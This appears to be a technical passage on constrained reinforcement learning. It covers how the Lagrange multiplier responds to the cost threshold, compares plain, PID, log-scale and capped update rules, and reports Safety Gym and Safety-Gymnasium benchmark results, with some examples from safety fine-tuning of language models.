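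$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda} \log \pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(c(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c \mid x]\Bigr).$$

Raising $\lambda$ lowers the probability of responses that cost more than the prompt's current average and raises the probability of those that cost less. Multiplying by $c(x,y)$ and averaging over responses and prompts gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[C] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c \mid x)\bigr].$$

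As long as the constraint has an effect, the expected cost at the solution equals $d$. Inverting the derivative then shows how the multiplier responds to the threshold:

$$\frac{d\lambda^*}{dd} = -\frac{\beta}{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\lambda^*}}(c \mid x)\bigr]}.$$

The variance measures how much costs differ between the model's responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts do not contribute, because the policy cannot choose its prompts. If nearly all responses to each prompt have the same cost, the variance is close to zero. Raising $\lambda$ then moves little probability to lower-cost responses, so even a small reduction in expected cost requires a large increase in $\lambda$.

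The three-response example shows the effect if the reference policy gives each response a third of the time.

| $d$ | $\lambda^*$ without KL penalty | $\lambda^*$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $\lambda^*$ at $\beta = 1$ | Cost variance at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.004 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 4.35 |
| −1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.93 |
| −2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 4.35 |
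| −3 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| −3.9 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| −3.99 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.03 |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy at $d = -3.9$ refuses about 97% of the time. Tightening the threshold by 0.09 from there raises the multiplier from 1.80 to 2.57. The same change near $d = -1$, where the policy still uses all three responses, raises it by only about 0.02. A cost model that scores responses 0.09 too high has the same effects, so an error that barely changes the multiplier at one threshold can change it substantially at another.

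When the threshold $d$ is close to the lowest achievable cost, $-4$, the multiplier in this example grows by about $0.77\beta$ each time the distance between them shrinks by a factor of ten. No finite multiplier brings the cost down to $-4$, because the formula would still leave some probability on the other two responses.

The multiplier can also rise steeply in the middle of the range. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = -1$, the policy gives the careful answer 98.7% of the time, and the variance is 0.12, compared with 2.0 at $d = 0$. The multiplier therefore rises by about 0.84 per unit of tightening at $d = -1$ and by 0.05 at $d = 0$. This steep stretch is a smoothed version of the corner in the original curve. A smaller $\beta$ does not always make the multiplier less sensitive, even though $\beta$ is in the numerator of the formula, because it also concentrates the policy on fewer responses.

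With the KL penalty, $\lambda^*$ is the slope of the best penalised objective, $J_R - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$, with respect to the threshold, not of the return alone. A stricter threshold lowers this objective partly by moving the best policy further from the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues calculated the relation for a seven-billion-parameter model. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. They state the threshold relative to the reference model's average cost. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the predicted average cost was 1.42 units above the reference model's, because pursuing helpfulness made the responses more harmful. Lowering the predicted average from 0.09 to 1.20 units below the reference required raising $\lambda$ from 0.35 to 0.50, or about 0.14 per unit. Lowering it from 4.54 to 5.39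 units below required raising $\lambda$ from 1.25 to 2.0, or about 0.88 per unit. By the formula above, these slopes imply an average cost variance of roughly 0.7 in the first range and 0.1 in the second.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models with these multipliers. The midpoints of the confidence intervals for the models' average costs were all within about 0.4 units of the predictions. The steep end of the curve is less certain than the rest, because a prompt's cost calculated from 128 samples cannot be lower than the cost of its safest sampled response. The researchers found that the calculated multipliers were too high when they used few responses per prompt, particularly for strict thresholds.

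### How large the multiplier can get

Any policy that meets the constraint with slack puts an upper limit on $\lambda^*$. Call the policy $\tilde\pi$. Its Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ cannot exceed $g(\lambda^*)$, which equals $R(d)$ when the duality gap is zero:

$$J_R(\tilde\pi) + \lambda^*\bigl(d - J_C(\tilde\pi)\bigr) \le R(d),$$

and therefore

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R(d) - J_R(\tilde\pi)}{d - J_C(\tilde\pi)}.$$

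The numerator is the return that $\tilde\pi$ gives up compared with the best policy, and the denominator is its slack. In the example without a KL penalty, constant refusal has a return of 0 and a slack of $d + 4$. At $d = 0$, the limit is $7/12$ and the true multiplier is $1/3$. At $d = -3$, both equal $2/3$.

A developer doesn't know $R(d)$ before training and has to use the highest possible return, 3 here, in its place. The limit is then $3/(d + 4)$, which is 0.75 at $d = 0$, 3 at $d = -3$, 30 at $d = -3.9$ and 300 at $d = -3.99$. It grows without bound as the threshold approaches the lowest achievable cost, because the slack of even the safest policy shrinks to zero. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) gives a limit of the same form. Its multipliers add up to at most $2/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the margin by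 which some policy meets every constraint.

Such limits can be far too high. Without a KL penalty, a multiplier of $2/3$ still solves the example at $d = -3.99$, where the cruder limit is 300. With a KL penalty, the same argument applies to the penalised objective. At $\beta = 1$, the limit calculated from a policy that always refuses is 1.35 at $d = -3$ and 2.13 at $d = -3.9$, while the true multipliers are 1.00 and 1.80.

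At $d = -5$, every policy in the example violates the constraint by at least one unit. Raising $\lambda$ therefore lowers $g(\lambda)$ without bound, so no finite multiplier minimises it, and the usual update rule raises $\lambda$ after every batch.

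## How the multiplier responds during training

Training approaches the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ by responding to an error after each batch, the measured cost minus the threshold. With an offset $b$, this error is

$$e = J_C + b - d .$$

The multiplier changes the policy, which changes the cost, which in turn changes the multiplier. Feedback loops like this tend to overshoot when the response is slow. The multiplier can keep rising after it is already large enough, because the cost has not fallen yet.

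### What a new threshold does to the error

Suppose the robot's cost has settled at a threshold of 35 hazard steps and the designer lowers the threshold to 25. The error jumps from 0 to +10, and $\lambda$ starts to rise. If the designer instead raised the threshold to 45, the error would be −10 and $\lambda$ would fall. If the robot had been spending only 15 steps in hazards, with $\lambda$ at zero, lowering the threshold from 35 to 25 would change the error from −20 to −10 and have no effect on training.

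The change in threshold sets the initial size of the error, but its duration depends on how far $\lambda$ has to travel. The plain rule adds $\eta e$ to $\lambda$ at each update. Between one settled state and the next, the errors therefore add up to

$$\sum_k e_k = \frac{\lambda^*_{\text{new}} - \lambda^*_{\text{old}}}{\eta},$$

provided that $\lambda$ stays above zero. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, tightening the threshold from −3.9 to −3.99 raises $\lambda^*$ by 0.77, and at $\eta = 0.04$ the errors then have to add up to about 19. They start at 0.09 and shrink, so this takes more than 200 updates. Near $d = -1$, the errors after the same tightening have to add up to just 0.5.

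An offset that appears during training, for example because the developer replaced the cost model, can affect the multiplier more slowly than an equal change in the threshold. Dai and colleagues estimate $J_C$ with a moving average of the cost model's outputs, so a new offset enters the error gradually as old scores drop out of the average, while a new threshold enters in full at the next update.

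### Why delay causes overshoot

A small model shows the mechanism. Let $J_\infty(\lambda)$ be the cost at which the policy would settle if $\lambda$ stayed fixed. It falls by $s$ for each unit of $\lambda$, and each policy update covers a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining distance:

$$J_{k+1} = J_k + \rho\,\bigl(J_\infty(\lambda_k) - J_k\bigr), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d).$$

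In an example with $\rho = 0.1$, $s = 20$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the cost has settled at 35 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Lowering the threshold to 25 raises the correct multiplier to 1.0. The cost first reaches 25 at update 14, but by then $\lambda$ has risen to 1.4 because every error so far has been positive. The excess penalty pushes the cost down to about 21 at update 23, after which the cost climbs back past 25. The multiplier always peaks when the cost falls to the threshold, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks.

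The cost's response depends on the product $\eta s$. If $\eta s$ is at most $\rho/4$, the cost approaches the threshold without oscillating. If it is between $\rho/4$ and 1, the cost oscillates but the oscillations die out, and above 1 they grow. In the example, $\eta s$ is 0.2 and $\rho/4$ is 0.025, so the oscillations die out.

The threshold changes this product by changing $s$, so a step size that suits one threshold may be too large or too small for another. With a KL penalty, $s$ equals the average cost variance divided by $\beta$. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, $s$ is 4.35 at $d = 0$ and 0.30 at $d = -3.9$. A step size of 0.04 with $\rho = 0.1$ therefore causes oscillations at the looser threshold, while at the stricter one the error eventually shrinks by only about 1.4% per update.

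Stooke and colleagues observed the quarter-cycle lag when training a simulated four-legged robot, whose cost and multiplier both oscillated throughout training. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks. Raising the multiplier's step size made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The model above predicts that the cycles get shorter but not that they disappear, probably because PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, however large $\lambda$ is. The larger step size also reduced returns, because the multiplier reacted to noise in the measured cost and swung between extremes.

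### The PID update

The plain rule is what engineers call integral control, since $\lambda$ is the accumulated total of past errors. Stooke and colleagues added a term for the present error and another for the cost's recent rise. At each iteration their rule computes

$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + e), \qquad \lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\, e + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\bigr).$$

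With $K_P = K_D = 0$ this is the plain rule, and $K_I$ is its step size.

The proportional term, $K_P e$, responds immediately to a new threshold and is zero when the error is zero. Suppose $K_P = 0.1$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $d = 25$, and the measured cost has been 45 for ten updates. The integral and proportional parts of $\lambda$ are then both 2. If the cost now falls to 15, the integral part drops to 1.9 and the proportional part drops to −1, so $\lambda$ falls from 4 to 0.9. The plain rule would have lowered $\lambda$ from 2 to 1.9.

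In the small model above, adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.1$ removes the overshoot. When the threshold drops from 35 to 25, $\lambda$ jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 and then declines to 1.0, while the excess cost shrinks by a fifth at each update. The integral term is still needed to hold $\lambda$ at 1.0, because the proportional term is zero when the cost equals the threshold.

In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, proportional control damped most oscillations to the noise level over a wide range of $K_I$, and returns stayed relatively high. The benefit faded once $K_I$ reached about 0.1, where the fast integral term dominated. They had to smooth the proportional and derivative inputs over many iterations because single-batch cost estimates were noisy. Smoothing brings back some of the delay that these terms are meant to remove.

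### The log-scale update

In the notation used here, the log-scale rule of Dai and colleagues is

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda\,(J_C - d), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda\, e^{\alpha \lambda (J_C - d)} .$$

The extra factor of $\lambda$ appears because the rule follows the gradient of $\lambda(J_C - d)$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$. The multiplier stays positive without a floor, but its speed now depends on its size. If the error is constant and each step is small, the rule is close to the differential equation $d\lambda/dk = \alpha e \lambda^2$, whose solution is

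$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_0} - \alpha e k .$$

The second training round used $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting multiplier of 0.5. Suppose that the average cost stays at −1. At $d = 0$, the error is −1 and $1/\lambda$ grows from 2 to 4 in 50 updates, so $\lambda$ halves. At $d = -3$, the same responses violate the constraint by 2. The approximation then gives $1/\lambda_k = 2 - 0.08k$, which reaches zero at update 25, where $\lambda$ would be infinite. Stepping the actual rule gives these values:

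| Update | $\lambda$ at $d = 0$ | $\lambda$ at $d = -3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.820 |
| 20 | 0.356 | 2.19 |
| 25 | 0.332 | 9.17 |
| 26 | 0.328 | 19.1 |
| 27 | 0.324 | 88 |
| 28 | 0.320 | about 100,000 |
| 50 | 0.249 | – |

The halving time is right. At $d = -3$, $\lambda$ under the discrete rule lags slightly behind the approximation and stays finite in exact arithmetic, but at update 29 it exceeds the largest double-precision number. The plain rule with a step size of 0.04 would raise $\lambda$ to only 2.5 by update 25.

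A real policy would not hold its average cost at −1 while the penalty rose. By this calculation, it has roughly $1/(\alpha \lambda_0 e)$ updates to respond, where $e$ is the violation. For a violation of 2, that is 50 updates with the first round's settings ($\alpha = 0.01$, $\lambda_0 = 1$), 25 with the second round's and 12.5 with the third's ($\alpha = 0.04$, $\lambda_0 = 1$). A cost model that scores every response one unit too high would raise the violation from 2 to 3 and shorten each of these times by a third.

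When $\lambda$ is small, the same factor makes the rule slow to respond. Suppose a long period of slack has reduced $\lambda$ to 0.01 and the developer then tightens the threshold, creating a violation of 2. At $\alpha = 0.04$, raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 takes about 1,125 updates, whereas the plain rule with the same step size takes two. A developer who starts with a loose threshold and tightens it later may therefore see almost no response for a long time, followed by a very rapid one.

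### Loss scaling

A large $\lambda$ also makes the policy's gradient large, which can destabilise training. Stooke and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$:

$$\frac{J_R - \lambda J_C}{1+\lambda} .$$

Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ makes the weights on return and cost add up to 1. They are 0.5 each at $\lambda = 1$, and 0.09 and 0.91 at $\lambda = 10$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the division does not change which policy is best. As $\lambda$ grows, it stops the policy from taking ever larger steps towards low cost, but at high $\lambda$ the policy learns very little from the reward.

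Any term outside the division keeps its full weight. Dai and colleagues leave one such term undivided, a loss that trains the model to keep imitating its original instruction data. They also add half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. After the division, the penalty always has weight $\beta/2$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Multiplying the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$ again gives

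$$J_R - \lambda J_C - \frac{\beta(1+\lambda)}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}} .$$

Measured against the reward, then, the KL penalty equals the nominal $\beta$ only at $\lambda = 1$ and grows as the constraint tightens. With a fixed $\beta$, a large enough $\lambda$ could bring the cost arbitrarily close to its minimum. Here, as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best policy approaches

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-2c(x,y)/\beta},$$

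which still gives some probability to costly responses. In the three-response example with $\beta = 4$, the average cost cannot fall below about −3.24, although constant refusal would cost −4. A threshold of −3.5 would be feasible on paper and unreachable in training. At the value of 0.1 that Dai and colleagues used, the effect in this example is negligible.

### Caps and infeasible thresholds

The log-scale rule that Dai and colleagues published has no upper limit on $\lambda$, and their listed training settings don't include one. In the three-response example with $d = -6$, even constant refusal violates the constraint by 2, so the error is always at least 2. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting value of 0.5, $\lambda$ would overflow by update 29 at the latest under the log-scale rule, while under the plain rule it would keep rising by at least 0.08 per update.

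Capping the multiplier at $\lambda_{\max}$ stops this growth, but training then settles on the best policy for $\lambda = \lambda_{\max}$, which still violates the infeasible threshold. A cap can also cause violations of a feasible threshold if meeting it requires a multiplier above $\lambda_{\max}$. With $\beta = 1$ and the unscaled KL penalty, a cap of 0.5 holds the average cost in the example at −1. Thresholds of −2, −3 and −6 would then all produce the same policy, and a developer comparing them might conclude that the threshold does not matter.

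Capping $\lambda$ does help after a threshold has been infeasible for a while. Suppose the plain rule has had an error of 2 for 1,000 updates at $\eta = 0.04$, so $\lambda$ has built up to about 80. Engineers call this build-up integral windup. If the developer then loosens the threshold enough to leave a slack of 1, $\lambda$ takes about 2,000 updates to return to zero. With a cap of 10, it takes 250.

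Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, cap the multiplier and divide the error by the threshold:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\Bigl(\lambda_{\max},\; \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda \tfrac{J_C - d}{d}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

They prove that if the cap has not taken effect during the first $N$ updates, the average measured cost over those updates is at most

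$$d + \frac{d\,(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_0)}{\eta_\lambda N} .$$

$\lambda$ accumulates the errors, so a persistent violation would eventually push it to the cap. The bound applies to the measured average, so individual policies may still exceed the threshold. If every measurement is 3 units too low, the true average may also exceed the threshold by 3.

Because the rule divides by $d$, a given offset changes the relative error more when the threshold is stricter. An offset of 3 changes it by 0.12 at $d = 25$ and by 0.6 at $d = 5$. The rule also requires a positive threshold. With the language-model threshold of −3 and an average cost of −1, the relative error would be $2/(-3)$, so $\lambda$ would fall during a violation.

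### Raising the limit during training

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tested derivative control by changing the cost limit partway through a run. After 5 million simulation steps, they raised it from 10 to 35 in a task with a simple point-like robot and from 50 to 100 in a task with a car.

Raising the limit creates slack, so the accumulated multiplier falls until the cost reaches the new limit. The multiplier is lowest at that point, so the cost can overshoot. The derivative term adds to $\lambda$ whenever the cost is rising, even below the limit. In both tasks, the cost rose more gradually and overshot less with this term.

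These tests covered only looser limits. A tighter limit puts the current policy in violation immediately. The derivative term then helps little because it is zero while the cost is falling, so the proportional term has to provide the early response. The derivative term does not include the threshold, so moving the threshold does not affect it directly, but an offset that appears suddenly during training registers as a rise in cost and briefly increases $\lambda$.

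### Moving the target gradually

Another way to avoid a sudden error is to move the target gradually. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace $d$ in the error with a reference value, $r(t)$, that starts at the current cost. If the cost is initially steady at $J_0$, their formula becomes

$$r(t) = d + (J_0 - d)\,(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t},$$

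where $c_r$ sets the speed. With $J_0 = 45$, $d = 25$ and $c_r = 0.1$, the reference is 39.7 at $t = 10$, 29.0 at $t = 30$ and 25.8 at $t = 50$. The initial error is zero however far away the threshold is.

The method is named after active disturbance rejection control. An estimator, called an observer, tracks changes in the cost and treats any change not due to $\lambda$ as a "disturbance", which includes noise and the policy's own learning. The rule then adjusts $\lambda$ to cancel the estimated disturbance. With the reference fixed at $d$, the rule reduces to a PID rule, and Zhang and colleagues show that the plain and PID updates are special cases.

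On a task in which a car pushes an object, trained with TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), the cost exceeded the limit 55% of the time during training with the plain rule, 45% with PID and 29% with the new rule. The spread between runs was only a few percentage points. For PPO with a simulated racing car, the rates were 81%, 72% and 47%, but the standard deviations were about 20 points. With DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, the rate on the racing-car task was 72% with PID and only slightly lower, 68%, with the new rule.

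In a separate PPO test on the racing car, removing either part of the method raised the violation rate. The rate was 33% with the full rule, 65% without the moving reference and 54% without the adaptive observer setting. PID had a rate of 79%. The speed $c_r$ still needs tuning. Across five values from 0.05 to 0.25, the violation rate for PPO ranged from 33% to 63% and was highest at the fastest speed.

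### The exact multiplier is all or nothing

The gradual rules above approximate an exact update that would be unusable. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$ for a fixed policy. Minimising $\lambda(d - J_C)$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ therefore gives 0 if the cost is below the threshold and $\lambda_{\max}$ if it is above. With $d = 25$ and $\lambda_{\max} = 10$, a cost of 24.9 gives $\lambda = 0$ and a cost of 25.1 gives $\lambda = 10$, so an offset of 0.2 can switch the penalty from zero to its maximum. A gradient update with a very large step size behaves almost the same way.

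Adding $\lambda^2/(2q)$ to the objective, where $q$ is a positive constant, makes the multiplier a continuous function of the cost, $\lambda = q \max(0, J_C - d)$, up to the cap. But this is only proportional control, so the multiplier stays positive only while the cost exceeds the threshold. If $q = 0.1$ and the task requires $\lambda = 0.5$, the cost settles 5 units above the threshold.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by adding a second cost average, $m(\lambda)$, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. Away from its limits, their multiplier satisfies

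$$\lambda = q\,\bigl(J_C + m(\lambda) - d\bigr).$$

If all episodes have the same cost, $m = J_C$, and the penalty begins when the cost passes $d/2$. With $d = 25$ and $q = 0.1$, the cost settles at 15 if the task needs $\lambda = 0.5$, at 25 if it needs $\lambda = 2.5$, and at 32.5 if it needs $\lambda = 4$. The cost therefore no longer settles at the threshold unless $q$ happens to match the task. Yu and colleagues' optimality result requires this match.

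Under this rule, an offset in the cost is also no longer equivalent to an equal change in the threshold. Adding a constant $b$ to every cost raises both $J_C$ and $m$, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by $2b$. If a cost model scored 3 units too high, a threshold of 25 would act like a threshold of 19.

With a threshold of 25, PPO-Lagrangian was in violation in 38.7% of updates for a simulated four-legged robot and 41.7% for a two-legged one. The new rule reduced these rates to 6.7% and 13.0%, even though its multiplier changed about ten times as much per update on average. Some of the improvement comes from starting the penalty early, since a variant that always used half the threshold as its reference point had a violation rate of 24.8% on the four-legged robot. The rest appears to come from adapting to the current cost.

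### A biased cost estimate acts as an offset

All of these rules depend on the estimate of $J_C$. If the estimate is 10 units too low, the plain rule stops changing $\lambda$ when the true cost is 10 units above the threshold. Better damping does not change the cost at which the loop settles.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, where robots learned from camera images. When they set the multiplier as earlier work had, from a cost critic's average prediction over stored past experience, the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the robots from learning safe policies. Standard corrections for biased critics did not solve the problem. Hogewind and colleagues attributed the bias to the camera's limited view, the use of old experience and the way the critic learned from its own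 predictions.

A constant error in the critic, like any offset, cancels in the policy update but not in the multiplier update. Hogewind and colleagues therefore kept the critic for the policy update and used the actual, undiscounted cost of each training episode to update $\lambda$. With this change, the robots learned safe policies in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, which used a four-legged robot, the cost ended slightly above the limit of 25. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made that robot much safer but lowered its return.

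Where costs cannot be negative, a developer can also limit the effect of bad predictions by replacing negative ones with zero. If a critic predicted −100 against a threshold of 25, the calculated slack would be 125 and $\lambda$ would fall to zero, even if the robot never left the hazards. With predictions floored at zero, the calculated slack cannot exceed 25. Neither remedy works for a language model's cost model, because it normally gives safe responses negative scores and there is no count of actual harm to use instead.

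## Measured effects of the cost limit in safe-RL benchmarks

Raising the cost threshold from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return in one standard robot task and made almost no difference in another. Most such measurements come from simulated robots, whose costs have no learned zero point that could be wrong.

### The tasks and the customary threshold of 25

In Safety Gym, a point-like robot, a car or a four-legged robot attempts one of three tasks: Goal (reach a series of positions), Button (press whichever button lights up) or Push (push a box to a series of positions). The floor may hold hazard circles, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout before every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, a step has a cost of 1 if it includes any unsafe contact or entry, even if two occur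 at once.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended this set. In its Circle task, the robot earns reward for driving around a circle and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary. In the Velocity tasks, walking and running robots earn reward for moving forward fast. Simsir and colleagues, who used six Velocity tasks, describe the cost as 1 for each step in which a robot exceeds that robot's speed limit.

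Safety Gym does not set a threshold, but many later researchers kept the 25 that Ray and colleagues had used. Simsir and colleagues (2026) used it for all ten of their tasks, and Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used it for all eight tasks in their benchmark, *CRAX*. This threshold allows 25 steps in a hazard in Goal, but 25 steps of speeding in a Velocity task. Some costs in CRAX grow as the robot goes further into a hazard, so for those costs 25 is not a count of steps.

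### Measuring the return-cost frontier

The most detailed study of the threshold's effect is in the March 2026 version of Spoor and colleagues' paper, which uses eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for the point-like robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push). The other four are Velocity tasks for the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the running robot HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant.

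Each measured frontier is a smoothed curve through 25 points, one for each fixed multiplier used to train PPO. The multipliers were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each setting was repeated with ten random seeds, for 35 million steps per run, and return and cost were averaged over the last 5% of training. The frontiers took 2,000 runs in total. Another 480 runs tested three ways of setting the multiplier: the plain update rule, a PID rule, and a fixed multiplier chosen for the threshold. These runs used two thresholds per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity.

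The frontier's slope varied between tasks and within some of them. For Button, the slope was roughly constant. For Circle, the frontier was steep at low costs and nearly flat above a cost of about 20. For Hopper, it was steep below 25, flatter from 25 to about 300, and then steep again.

The Hopper curve becomes steeper again as the threshold rises, so it cannot be the true frontier if the theory is right that the frontier is concave. The measured frontiers therefore show what PPO found in 35 million steps, which can be worse than the best possible policy. They also depend on the algorithm. In a smaller test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues found that PPO had a better trade-off than SAC, which learns from stored experience.

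A steeper frontier does not make a constraint more restrictive when return and cost are on different scales. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the constraint is generally more restrictive in the velocity tasks because the frontiers there are steeper, but they also attribute the steeper slopes to larger scales of return and cost. The order can reverse when the change in return is measured as a share of return. Each additional unit of cost raised return by roughly 4% of its value at the looser threshold in Goal, for costs between about 9 and 25, but by less than 1% in the velocity task Walker2d, for costs between about 3 and 23.

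### Returns at two thresholds

The table gives the average return for the two automatic update rules, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Thresholds | Plain rule, stricter | Plain rule, looser | PID rule, stricter | PID rule, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10, 25 | 6.62 (9.1) | 22.83 (25.5) | 22.34 (27.5) | 24.73 (30.8) |
| Circle | 10, 25 | 42.43 (9.6) | 41.80 (19.9) | 41.30 (4.1) | 46.10 (23.4) |
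| Button | 10, 25 | 0.47 (7.8) | 5.59 (26.7) | 3.83 (15.6) | 5.41 (24.9) |
| Push | 10, 25 | 0.59 (8.9) | 4.38 (25.4) | 1.98 (10.7) | 5.49 (20.4) |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,444 (26.6) | 1,713 (347.5) |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,400 (381.7) | 3,132 (29.8) | 4,089 (417.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,940 (315.4) | 2,965 (16.8) | 3,366 (387.0) |
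| Ant | 25, 400 | 3,387 (27.8) | 2,727 (323.5) | 3,332 (18.6) | 2,204 (376.7) |

Goal and Circle use the same robot and the same pair of thresholds. With the plain rule, raising the threshold in Goal increased the return from 6.62 to 22.83, or about one unit of return per extra unit of cost. In Circle, raising the threshold doubled the average cost but did not improve the return. This is probably because the robot in Circle can stay inside the boundary by following a slightly tighter circle, which loses little return, whereas in Goal the hazards lie between the robot and its targets.

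The drop in Circle's return probably starts at a much lower cost than the smoothed frontier suggests. With a fixed multiplier, the robot had a return of 43.42 at a cost of 3.91, well inside the region that Spoor and colleagues describe as steep.

In the velocity tasks, raising the threshold 16-fold, to 400, increased the return under the plain rule by only 9% for Walker2d and 7% for HalfCheetah. Hopper exceeded its speed limit far more often, and its cost rose from 24.5 to 357.8, but its return did not change. With the PID rule, Walker2d's return rose by 31%, although its average cost slightly exceeded the threshold.

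Ant's return fell with both multiplier update rules when the cost threshold was loosened. A looser threshold cannot lower the best achievable return, so the drop must come from training. With the PID rule, the standard deviation across seeds grew from 73 to 4,392, which suggests that a few runs failed badly and lowered the average.

Single runs can also exceed the threshold when the average does not. For Circle at a threshold of 25, the plain rule's cost averaged 19.9 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the costs were normally distributed, about one run in four would exceed 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should therefore train at a stricter threshold than the one they need. In Circle, such a margin would reduce the return only slightly, but in Goal, lowering the threshold by 5 would reduce it by about a fifth.

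### Fixed multipliers that miss their threshold

Spoor and colleagues also used the sweep to choose a fixed multiplier for each threshold, then trained new policies with those multipliers. In every task, the multiplier was higher for the stricter threshold, as expected from theory. The new policies' costs were often far from the intended ones.

| Task | Stricter threshold | Multiplier | Measured cost | Looser threshold | Multiplier | Measured cost |
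|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 3.9 | 25 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 8.5 | 25 | 2.31 | 25.5 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 11.4 | 25 | 4.33 | 14.1 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 11.9 | 25 | 0.73 | 28.1 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 6.3 | 400 | 0.07 | 428.9 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 3.0 | 400 | 0.53 | 410.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 4.8 | 400 | 0.79 | 283.8 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.61 | 506.3 |

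In Circle, the multiplier meant to produce a cost of 25 produced a cost of 4.8. All four velocity robots also ended with costs far below 25. One of them, Ant, had an average return of −2,602, compared with more than 3,300 under both automatic rules. Spoor and colleagues attribute Button's cost of 14.1, instead of 25, to the smoothing of the frontier.

Differences between seeds are probably part of the explanation too. For HalfCheetah with a threshold of 400, the mean cost was 284 and the standard deviation was 428. Costs cannot be negative, so some runs must have had very high costs while many had low ones. The average cost can therefore be close to the threshold even when few runs end near it.

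The training method may add to this problem. Like Stooke and colleagues before them, Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. If $g_R$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of return and cost, the policy moves in the direction

$$g_R - \lambda\,\frac{\lVert g_R\rVert}{\lVert g_C\rVert}\,g_C .$$

At a point on a smooth frontier, the two gradients point the same way, because otherwise a small change to the policy could raise the return without raising the cost. The expression then reduces to $(1-\lambda)\,g_R$. With exact gradients, a fixed multiplier would therefore move the policy from any point on the frontier to one of its ends, the high-return end if the multiplier is below 1 and the low-cost end if it is above 1.

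The velocity results fit this account, since multipliers between 1.11 and 1.70 gave costs below 7, while those of 0.79 or less gave costs of 284 or more. The navigation results fit it less well, because multipliers as high as 7.95 still gave intermediate costs. Noise in the estimated gradients probably weakens the effect in the navigation tasks. An automatic rule avoids the problem because it keeps adjusting $\lambda$.

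### Which update rule wins depends on the threshold

Ray and colleagues recommend ranking any policy that violates the constraint below every policy that meets it. Spoor and colleagues likewise compare returns only among methods whose average cost is within the threshold. By this comparison, the plain rule was best in seven of the sixteen combinations of task and threshold, the PID rule in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, Goal with a threshold of 25, all three methods violated the constraint. Walker2d was the only task with the same winner at both thresholds.

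In Button, Push and Hopper, the plain rule won at the stricter threshold and the PID rule won at the looser one; the reverse held in Ant. Spoor and colleagues attribute these changes in ranking to how restrictive the constraint is, but some of them depend on very small differences in cost. In Push at a threshold of 10, the PID rule had more than three times the plain rule's return but lost because its cost was 10.7. In Goal at a threshold of 25, the plain rule and the fixed multiplier failed with costs of about 25.5.

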